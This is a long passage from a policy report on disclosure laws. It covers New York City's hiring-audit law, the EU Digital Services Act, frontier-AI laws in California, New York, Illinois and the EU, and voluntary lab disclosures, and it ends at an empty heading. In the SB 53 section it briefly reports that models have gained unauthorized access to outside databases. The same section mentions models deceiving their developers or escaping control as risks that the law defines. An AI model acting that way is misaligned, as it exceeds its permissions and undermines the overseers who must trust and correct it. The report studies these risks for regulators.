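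The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares one group's chances with those of the most successful group:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

For example, if a retailer's screening tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 51 of 200 women (25.5%), the women's impact ratio is 25.5 ÷ 30, or 0.85. Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether there was discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with Local Law 144 by publishing the figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

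When a tool scores applicants and leaves the employer to set a cutoff, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

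### 391 employers, 18 audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023 the students checked the websites and job pages of 391 employers, most of which had hired graduates of Cornell University, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

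The students did not apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. They may also have missed some documents, since employers had put them in odd places such as page footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions. Only 31% of the documents that the students thought might be audits were audits. Job seekers would probably do no better, and none of the audits explained the numbers well enough to help them decide whether to apply.

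Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish an audit, so the 5% rate may understate compliance. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers use the same online test, but one gives the test 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, while the other does the reverse. Only the first has to publish an audit.

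Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a search might find no documents from an employer. The employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it has. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have sent its notices by email. It may never have heard of the law, may have posted the documents somewhere obscure, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Some of these are breaches and some are not, and the researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell which reason applies.

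Employers had discretion to decide whether the law applied to them. When the researchers contacted employers through Consumer Reports, a consumer organization, 23 of the 26 that replied said it did not. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

### Why silence is the safer choice

Applicants can't identify the worst employers by their failure to publish an audit, because employers that don't use a covered tool publish nothing either. Suppose 40 of 100 employers use a covered tool and five of those publish an audit. Of the 95 that publish nothing, 35 use a covered tool. An applicant who finds no audit should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that the employer uses a covered tool only from 40% to 37%, which gives her no reason to avoid that employer.

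An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 takes a clear risk, because it gives rejected applicants and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission evidence that would otherwise be hard to get. Local Law 144 has a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination suit can cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine, particularly if nobody can show that the client is required to conduct an audit.

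There is some evidence that employers have withheld unfavorable audits. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues describe, several auditors said that clients with covered tools had paid for audits and declined to publish them. One employer took down an audit that had reported ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. It did not answer the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in New York. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. The gap is consistent with employers publishing mainly good results, but interviews with a few auditors can't establish how large the bias is.

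### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. One industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law would not cover all such software, so null compliance limits this comparison too, because a company without a public audit may not have needed one.

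In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier figure, nine in 386, is a share of individual ratios rather than audits. Those 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, an average of about 30 each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, a report with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one. So employers publish some unfavorable figures, and one low ratio in a long table is weak evidence against a tool, especially if the group is small.

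Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Imagine that the retailer's tool also screened 50 people of unknown sex. Gerchick and colleagues work out how far such people could move the result by assuming that all of them belong to one group:

Lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)

Highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

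If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 51 ÷ 250, or 20.4%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.68. If the tool had instead advanced all 50 women, the ratio would be 1.35. A tool with a published ratio of 0.85 could therefore fail the four-fifths rule or favor women.

Across the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the law provides the least information to the people for whom employers have the fewest records. The groups this affected most often were Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and American Indians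 and Alaska Natives.

An audit may not describe the employer that posted it. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company with a harsh cutoff can post results that mostly reflect other companies' applicants. Auditors can also use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did. Some of those audits used scores from a random number generator, which don't measure how the tool treats people.

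Even so, some companies presented the results as evidence that their tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version gave no applicant numbers for any group. An audit can't support that conclusion if it is missing a lot of data or covers only race and sex.

The audits were also hard to preserve. Some employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new year's at the same web address. The researchers could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. For the other 12, they could not tell whether the employer had stopped using the tool, stopped complying or moved the file. Without a version number, they often could not tell whether a change in the ratios meant that the tool had changed.

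### Two readers of the same audits

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, covered two years of DCWP's work. The agency received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, operators misdirected 75% of them.

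Better operators would not have produced many more complaints, because an applicant can complain only if she knows that the employer used a tool to assess her and relied on it enough for the law to apply. She can't know how much the employer relied on it unless the employer tells her, and applicants have no general right to be told why they were rejected.

DCWP itself reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Neither review establishes how many breaches there were, but the difference shows how much the usefulness of a public disclosure depends on how carefully someone reads it. The material was already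 available, yet DCWP, which has the power to impose penalties, missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff found.

DCWP had warned the City Council in June 2025 that it was badly placed to do this work, because it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga said the agency would continue an "education-first approach" and mentioned that there had been few complaints. The low number of complaints is worthless as evidence of compliance, for the reasons above.

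### A stronger agency with other priorities

DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could help officials decide whether the law covers a tool, because they could see how a recruiter uses a score and judge whether the employer's account of it is plausible.

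The agency has also become much more aggressive overall. Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over around the start of 2026. In May, his *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) reported an authorized staff of 561, the largest in the agency's history, though only 409 posts were filled. His long list of the year's cases covered delivery apps, fast food franchises and a used car dealer, but included none under Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) gave similar advice and told companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them.

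New York City legislators have so far focused on getting more information and oversight. The City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. According to Hoodline, a bill introduced in May would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. Neither measure would settle which employers must publish an audit.

In *Remarks as Prepared*, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that "more disclosure" can correct large differences in power, and praised clear rules such as a minimum wage for delivery workers. He was speaking about companies that use personal data to set prices and pay, but his argument also applies to hiring audits. A delivery worker gets the minimum wage without reading anything, whereas an applicant under Local Law 144 has to find an audit, understand it and give up a possible job before her choice can put any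 pressure on the employer.

Illinois has a clearer rule. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation there, regardless of what the employer publishes. Employers must also tell workers that they are using AI, although the state has postponed the detailed rules on how. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires a more detailed notice but no bias audit. Enforcing a ban still requires evidence, and published ratios are one of the few ways for outsiders to get it, so a ban and mandatory publication would work better together than either does alone.

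Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help inside companies, where it may lead employers to measure their tools and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. That is a change in behavior, but it may not reduce discrimination, because the applicants now face human recruiters, whose selection rates nobody has to audit.

### Platform reports before 2023

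Social media companies had published reports for years before European law required them to. Google began releasing figures on government requests in 2010, and other companies followed, each choosing what to count. Germany made half-yearly reports compulsory for large social networks in 2018, under a law that also required them to remove illegal content quickly.

The first German reports were hard to compare. Facebook reported about 1,700 complaints under the law for the first half of 2018, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. Facebook had made its form for these complaints difficult to find, so many users complained through its ordinary reporting tool, and the company left those complaints out of its report. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting. The office could do this because it had no doubt that the law covered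 Facebook, and because Facebook's figure was implausibly low compared with the other companies' figures.

### What the Digital Services Act added

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. The European Commission publishes a list of these platforms, which it selects mainly by whether they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a listed platform doesn't publish a required report, outsiders can tell that it has broken the law, so null compliance rarely arises.

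These platforms must publish a report every six months with totals for their moderation decisions, the error rates of their automated systems, and the number of moderators who work in each EU language. For each decision, they must also file a record in the Commission's public database, giving the type of restriction, the reason, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect data for the reports using a Commission template, so that each company counts the same things over the same period.

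A common format makes figures comparable but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own reports. Much of the data was inconsistent, and X's was the worst. *Disarranged Harmonization* later examined X's records and found them still implausible.

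The database's more basic limit is that it does not contain the posts. A researcher can see that a platform removed 10,000 posts as hate speech within an hour, but not whether they were hate speech or what the platform left up. To answer such questions, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data under the Act for studies of serious risks to society. That procedure began only in late October 2025. Platforms must also give qualified researchers access to publicly available data, such as posts and view counts.

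### How the Commission used the reports

The Commission has read at least some of what platforms publish. When it opened an investigation of X in December 2023, it cited the company's transparency report as evidence. X's next report showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20% and the number of EU languages it covered from 11 to seven. This prompted the Commission to use its legal powers in May 2024 to demand details and internal documents about the cuts, which it might not otherwise have known to ask about.

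On December 5, 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about who had been verified, that X's ad archive lacked required information, and that X had obstructed researchers seeking public data. Two of the three breaches were failures to disclose. None concerned the accuracy of X's records in the moderation database, although researchers had been pointing out faults in those records for about two years.

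In October 2025 the Commission also reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. TikTok later made binding commitments to improve its archive of advertisements. These cases are good evidence that the Commission will enforce a duty to disclose, but much weaker evidence that disclosure improves moderation, because a platform can fix its archive and open its data without making better decisions about posts.

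### What made the difference

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | Mostly the employer | The Commission, mainly from user numbers |
| Central archive | None | A public database of moderation decisions |
| Standard format | Prescribed calculations, but no standard layout | A template for reports and fixed fields for records |
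| Expert reader | An agency that said it lacked the expertise, and a few researchers | Commission staff, national regulators, outside auditors and researchers |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The archive and the format mostly saved researchers labor. Gerchick and colleagues needed hundreds of hours to gather 116 audits, while researchers studying platforms could download hundreds of millions of records. Both groups found serious faults. Expert readers with legal powers made more difference. The Commission used figures on X's moderators to make a formal demand, while DCWP reviewed 32 companies and noticed one problem. The size of the penalty probably mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of regulators' willingness to impose it, and New York has barely tested its penalties.

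A disclosure law first needs to settle which employers it covers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive with a standard format and permanent copies of old audits. That would help anyone studying the employers that publish, but it would not show which of the others were required to. Wright and colleagues would base coverage on a tool's purpose, so the law would apply to any software that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

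New York could also require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement each year saying that it has published an audit, that it uses no such tool, or that it uses one the law does not cover, and why. A false statement would be an offense in itself, as a false monthly crash report was before American regulators stopped requiring those reports. Employers would find this a nuisance, and some would still lie. But each company that has not published an audit would have to commit to one explanation, which a former recruiter could contradict and an inspector could check.

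## What frontier labs must disclose, and to whom

Frontier labs develop the most capable AI models. Under American state law, their main duties depend on how much computation they use to train a model, and they usually don't disclose that figure. This puts them in a similar position to New York City employers, who largely decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them.

### Four kinds of document

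A safety framework is a lab's published statement of which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The lab might promise tighter security once a model can give expert help with a biological weapon. A system card covers a single model, while a risk report assesses the danger from a lab's models more broadly, including models that only its own staff use. A lab files an incident report to tell a government that something has gone wrong.

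The framework and the card are most useful together. A card may show that a model failed a safety test, but a reader needs the framework to know what the lab had promised to do in that case.

Several labs published frameworks and system cards before any law required them. California's legislators acknowledged this when they made such documents mandatory, but found that some labs' reporting was too inconsistent or inadequate to protect the public.

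### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started to train such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

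SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the lab decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these subjects. A lab can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

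When a lab releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card if it has the required contents. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law would not cover a model that wrongly refused car loans to thousands of people, even if the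 refusals caused severe hardship.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential document from frontier developers. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these documents through records requests, but from January 2027 the office must send the legislature a yearly report with anonymized totals.

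SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model's deception of its developer counts if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases. If such a break-in hurt nobody and the model did not deceive its developer, the lab would probably not have to report it. That is a serious weakness, since reports of harmless collisions helped American regulators investigate Waymo's robotaxis.

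Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it withholds a required document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. For a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

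### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed a stricter law in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's definitions and most of its publication duties, but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

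The RAISE Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry it out. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This should reduce null compliance, because a listed lab has accepted that the law applies to it, although the list won't show which of its models are covered.

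Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions and the 72-hour deadline, and adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. Developers must start filing statements with the state in January 2027, but they don't have to publish a framework or undergo an audit until January 2028.

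Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because a lab is unlikely to build a separate product for each state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups them together, because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, which would take a court or Congress. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) reports that in March 2026, after two attempts in Congress had failed, the White House proposed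 a federal standard that would override state rules. Illinois passed its law anyway, and in November Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53. SB 53 provides that it will give way if Congress passes an overriding law.

### General-purpose models in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Most developers must keep technical documentation ready for the office, tell companies that build on a model about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold,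 and the Commission can designate smaller models too.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A lab that signs its safety chapter gives the AI Office its safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on sale, a report on why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The lab publishes summaries of these documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also commits signatories to describe how they intend a model to behave, the subject of GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show its compliance in some other way.

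The Code is much stricter than California about stolen weights. A signatory must report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
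| Threshold for the main safety duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Lab describes its use of them | Lab describes its use of them | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
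| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York, in the bill the Senate passed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who sees what

| Document | Public | Governments | Outside evaluators | Business customers and affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published version, possibly with redactions | The same in the three states, while the AI Office gets the full version from signatories | Unredacted version for Illinois auditors from 2028 | Published version |
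| System card | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The same in the three states, while signatories send the AI Office a fuller model report | Unredacted version for Illinois auditors, and whatever a lab shares with its testers | Published version, and in Europe further technical information for companies that build on the model |
| Risk report on internal use | Nothing, unless the lab publishes it | Confidential summaries in the three states | Whatever the lab shares | Nothing, unless the lab publishes it |
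| Incident report | Anonymized totals at most | The full report | No general right to see it | No general right to see it |

Governments receive the most information, but American states mostly receive summaries the labs write themselves. A summary of an internal risk assessment could leave out a test result that worried the lab's own engineers. The law forbids misleading statements, but an official who has only the summary would have trouble recognizing one.

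Neither California's nor New York's law gives outside evaluators a right to test a model, so they depend on labs to grant access voluntarily. A lab must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but it could meet that requirement by truthfully reporting that none did.

Suppose the car lender builds a loan assistant on a frontier model. In Europe, the lender would be entitled to information about the model's abilities and limits. In the three American states, it could read the published documents or try to negotiate a contract that gives it more. The documents might describe in detail whether the model can help make a weapon, but the lender needs to know how often the model misreads pay slips.

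The refused applicant, as with model cards, gets nothing about her own case from any of these documents.

### How much can governments verify?

The California law follows the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Labs know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence. The government is then supposed to check what they publish. This arrangement lets labs update their tests as models change, without waiting for legislators to revise them.

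Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach lets government bodies verify what labs tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a lab, demand test data or run its own tests. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that California has no dedicated regulator for these models and divides oversight among several bodies.

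The attorney general could obtain a lab's documents in a lawsuit, and SB 53 requires labs to keep the unredacted versions for five years. But someone would first have to suspect a violation. Critics have already alleged violations, based largely on what labs published.

An earlier version of the bill included a stronger check, a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, but its sponsors removed it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Ziosi and colleagues think California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. Two of the report's writers have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the issue, one to the Office of Emergency Services and one to Anthropic.

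New York's new office can write rules and may require labs to send it more information, such as what they learned after an incident. It will also have a steady income from fees the labs pay, unlike the city agency that received no new resources to enforce the law on hiring tools. But the RAISE Act gives it no express power to inspect a lab or test a model.

Illinois relies on private auditors. From 2028, a lab must give its auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read those documents on the lab's premises without taking notes. The lab and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state's copy is also redacted, so officials may be unable to read the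 most important passage.

The auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the law and with its own framework. If the framework sets a low standard, a lab could pass a careful audit and still release a dangerous model. But the audit would catch a lab that promised a safety test and never ran it, which outsiders can rarely discover from a system card. The lab chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has some reason to be lenient.

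The AI Office has by far the strongest powers of the four. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. So only European officials could repeat a test to check whether a lab had reported the result correctly. They would need enough skilled staff to do this, and the office has been able to use these powers for only four months.

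### Employees who can speak up

Officials who can't look inside a lab may depend on someone who works there. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The lab can't punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

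An employee who loses her job has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her because the lab holds most of the records about why it dismissed her. If she wins, the court can also make the lab pay her legal fees.

The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act. It does not mention journalists. An engineer outside the safety team who notices that a test never took place has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations. That law may not help her if the danger is serious but nobody has broken a law.

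Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, give those who report monthly updates on the investigation, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. The quarterly reports would make it harder for directors to claim that nobody had told them.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The bill the Illinois Senate passed closely followed California's but left out the rule that shifts the burden of proof to the lab.

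### Models below the threshold

The three states chose 10²⁶ operations to single out the most powerful models, but the threshold may already miss many of them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used less computation than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

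The state laws count the computation used in all stages of training, so a lab can't avoid them by splitting the work. If it uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the laws apply. But Anthropic's figure seems to include the later stages too. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified this. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that the largest Claude models used more.

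Under SB 53, one model above the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, but most of the law's duties apply only to frontier models. The law requires a transparency report only when a lab releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A lab doesn't have to report incidents involving smaller models, although the law encourages it to. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models. A lab that promised to apply its own framework to every model might have to follow it for smaller models too, but a court would have to decide that.

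The whistleblower rules are broader, covering dangers from a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size. An Anthropic safety researcher who reported a danger from a smaller Claude model would still be protected.

Labs often publish reports that the law doesn't require. Anthropic publishes system cards with its major releases, so if Kaplan's figures are right, many of its 2026 cards went beyond what SB 53 required. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold, so its developer would have to give information to the AI Office. But the American public would have no legal right to a system card for that model, and a lab in a hurry could publish a shorter or later one without breaking SB 53.

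Null compliance is a problem here too, because outsiders can't easily tell which models are covered. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, so a researcher who relied on them could wrongly accuse Anthropic of failing to publish a required report.

By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature any changes to the definition, after considering whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. Legislators would then have to pass a new law to make those changes. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

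Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would bring in more models, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation, and outsiders would still have to guess. Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs use it to set limits on their own progress. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Outsiders would again have to trust the lab's figure.

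A simpler rule would require every large frontier developer to report on each major model it releases, regardless of how much computation its training used. Anyone can see that a lab has released a model, and revenue is easier to check than a training run. The rule would sometimes require a report on a harmless model, but that report could be short. The rule would not cover a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislators foresaw that problem in SB 53 and left it for a later law.

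## Whether frontier labs' disclosures have changed what they do

Frontier labs publish a good deal that no law requires. There is good evidence that outside pressure makes them publish more, at least for a time, but much weaker evidence that publishing changes how they train, test or release their models. A lab can publish more without telling outsiders anything they can use, and even when outsiders do learn something important, the lab may not change what it does.

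### A ranking of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they make public, such as how much energy they used to train a model and whether outsiders tested it before release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

For the first edition, the researchers scored ten companies on what they had already published. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, the companies released new information on 16.6 of the questions, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. Several revealed for the first time how much computation they had used for training, and companies set up internal procedures for preparing their answers. A request from academics and the prospect of a low public score seem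 to have been enough to prompt these changes, which no law required.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. But every company faced the same new questions, and Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost two, five and six points, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new questions may have suited some companies better than others, but gaps this wide suggest that OpenAI, Meta and Mistral became less open compared with the rest.

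Mistral's score may also have fallen because the researchers had to collect its information themselves in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. However, the researchers also had to do this for Anthropic, whose score barely moved.

Companies can stop making voluntary disclosures whenever they choose. The developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Its total score was still 66, up from 25 in 2023, so a rising total can hide the loss of specific information.

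IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. A commercial developer can therefore answer almost every question. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, and a frontier lab would help its rivals more by describing how it trains its models. The three top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which can ask questions before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one, which would explain why the ranking has had only a limited effect on them.

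A company can also score high even when outsiders can't check what it discloses. Companies published many test results in 2025, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions will look better than it is.

The index may have influenced lawmakers more than labs. According to Wan and colleagues, the first edition contributed to the European Union's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. Companies can't drop those requirements when they lose interest.

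### What the training-data law produced

Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about, so California's AB 2013 is a test of whether a law can get them to disclose more than a ranking can. Shen and colleagues examined what developers posted after the law took effect.

OpenAI's short document lists kinds of data: publicly available material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising and search to YouTube, and acknowledged in it that the datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to guarantee protection for copyright or personal data, or to change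 how developers train their models.

The novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book learns almost nothing from Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted work. The statements would not score well on the index either, because its 2025 criteria included naming the five largest sources of each kind of data, and OpenAI's description lists only the kinds.

xAI sued instead of arguing over the details. It told a federal court that AB 2013 unlawfully forces companies to speak and to reveal trade secrets, handing competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. The other companies' statements make that hard to believe, since a rival could learn very little from them. xAI may reasonably fear that a court would demand more than its competitors chose to post. Its better argument is that the law never makes clear how consumers would use the information, which is much the same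 as Shen and colleagues' own complaint about the gap between the law's purpose and its requirements.

The law led OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to produce documents, which a request could not have guaranteed. But the companies provided only "a high-level summary", the level of detail lawmakers had already accepted.

### What an outsider found inside Anthropic

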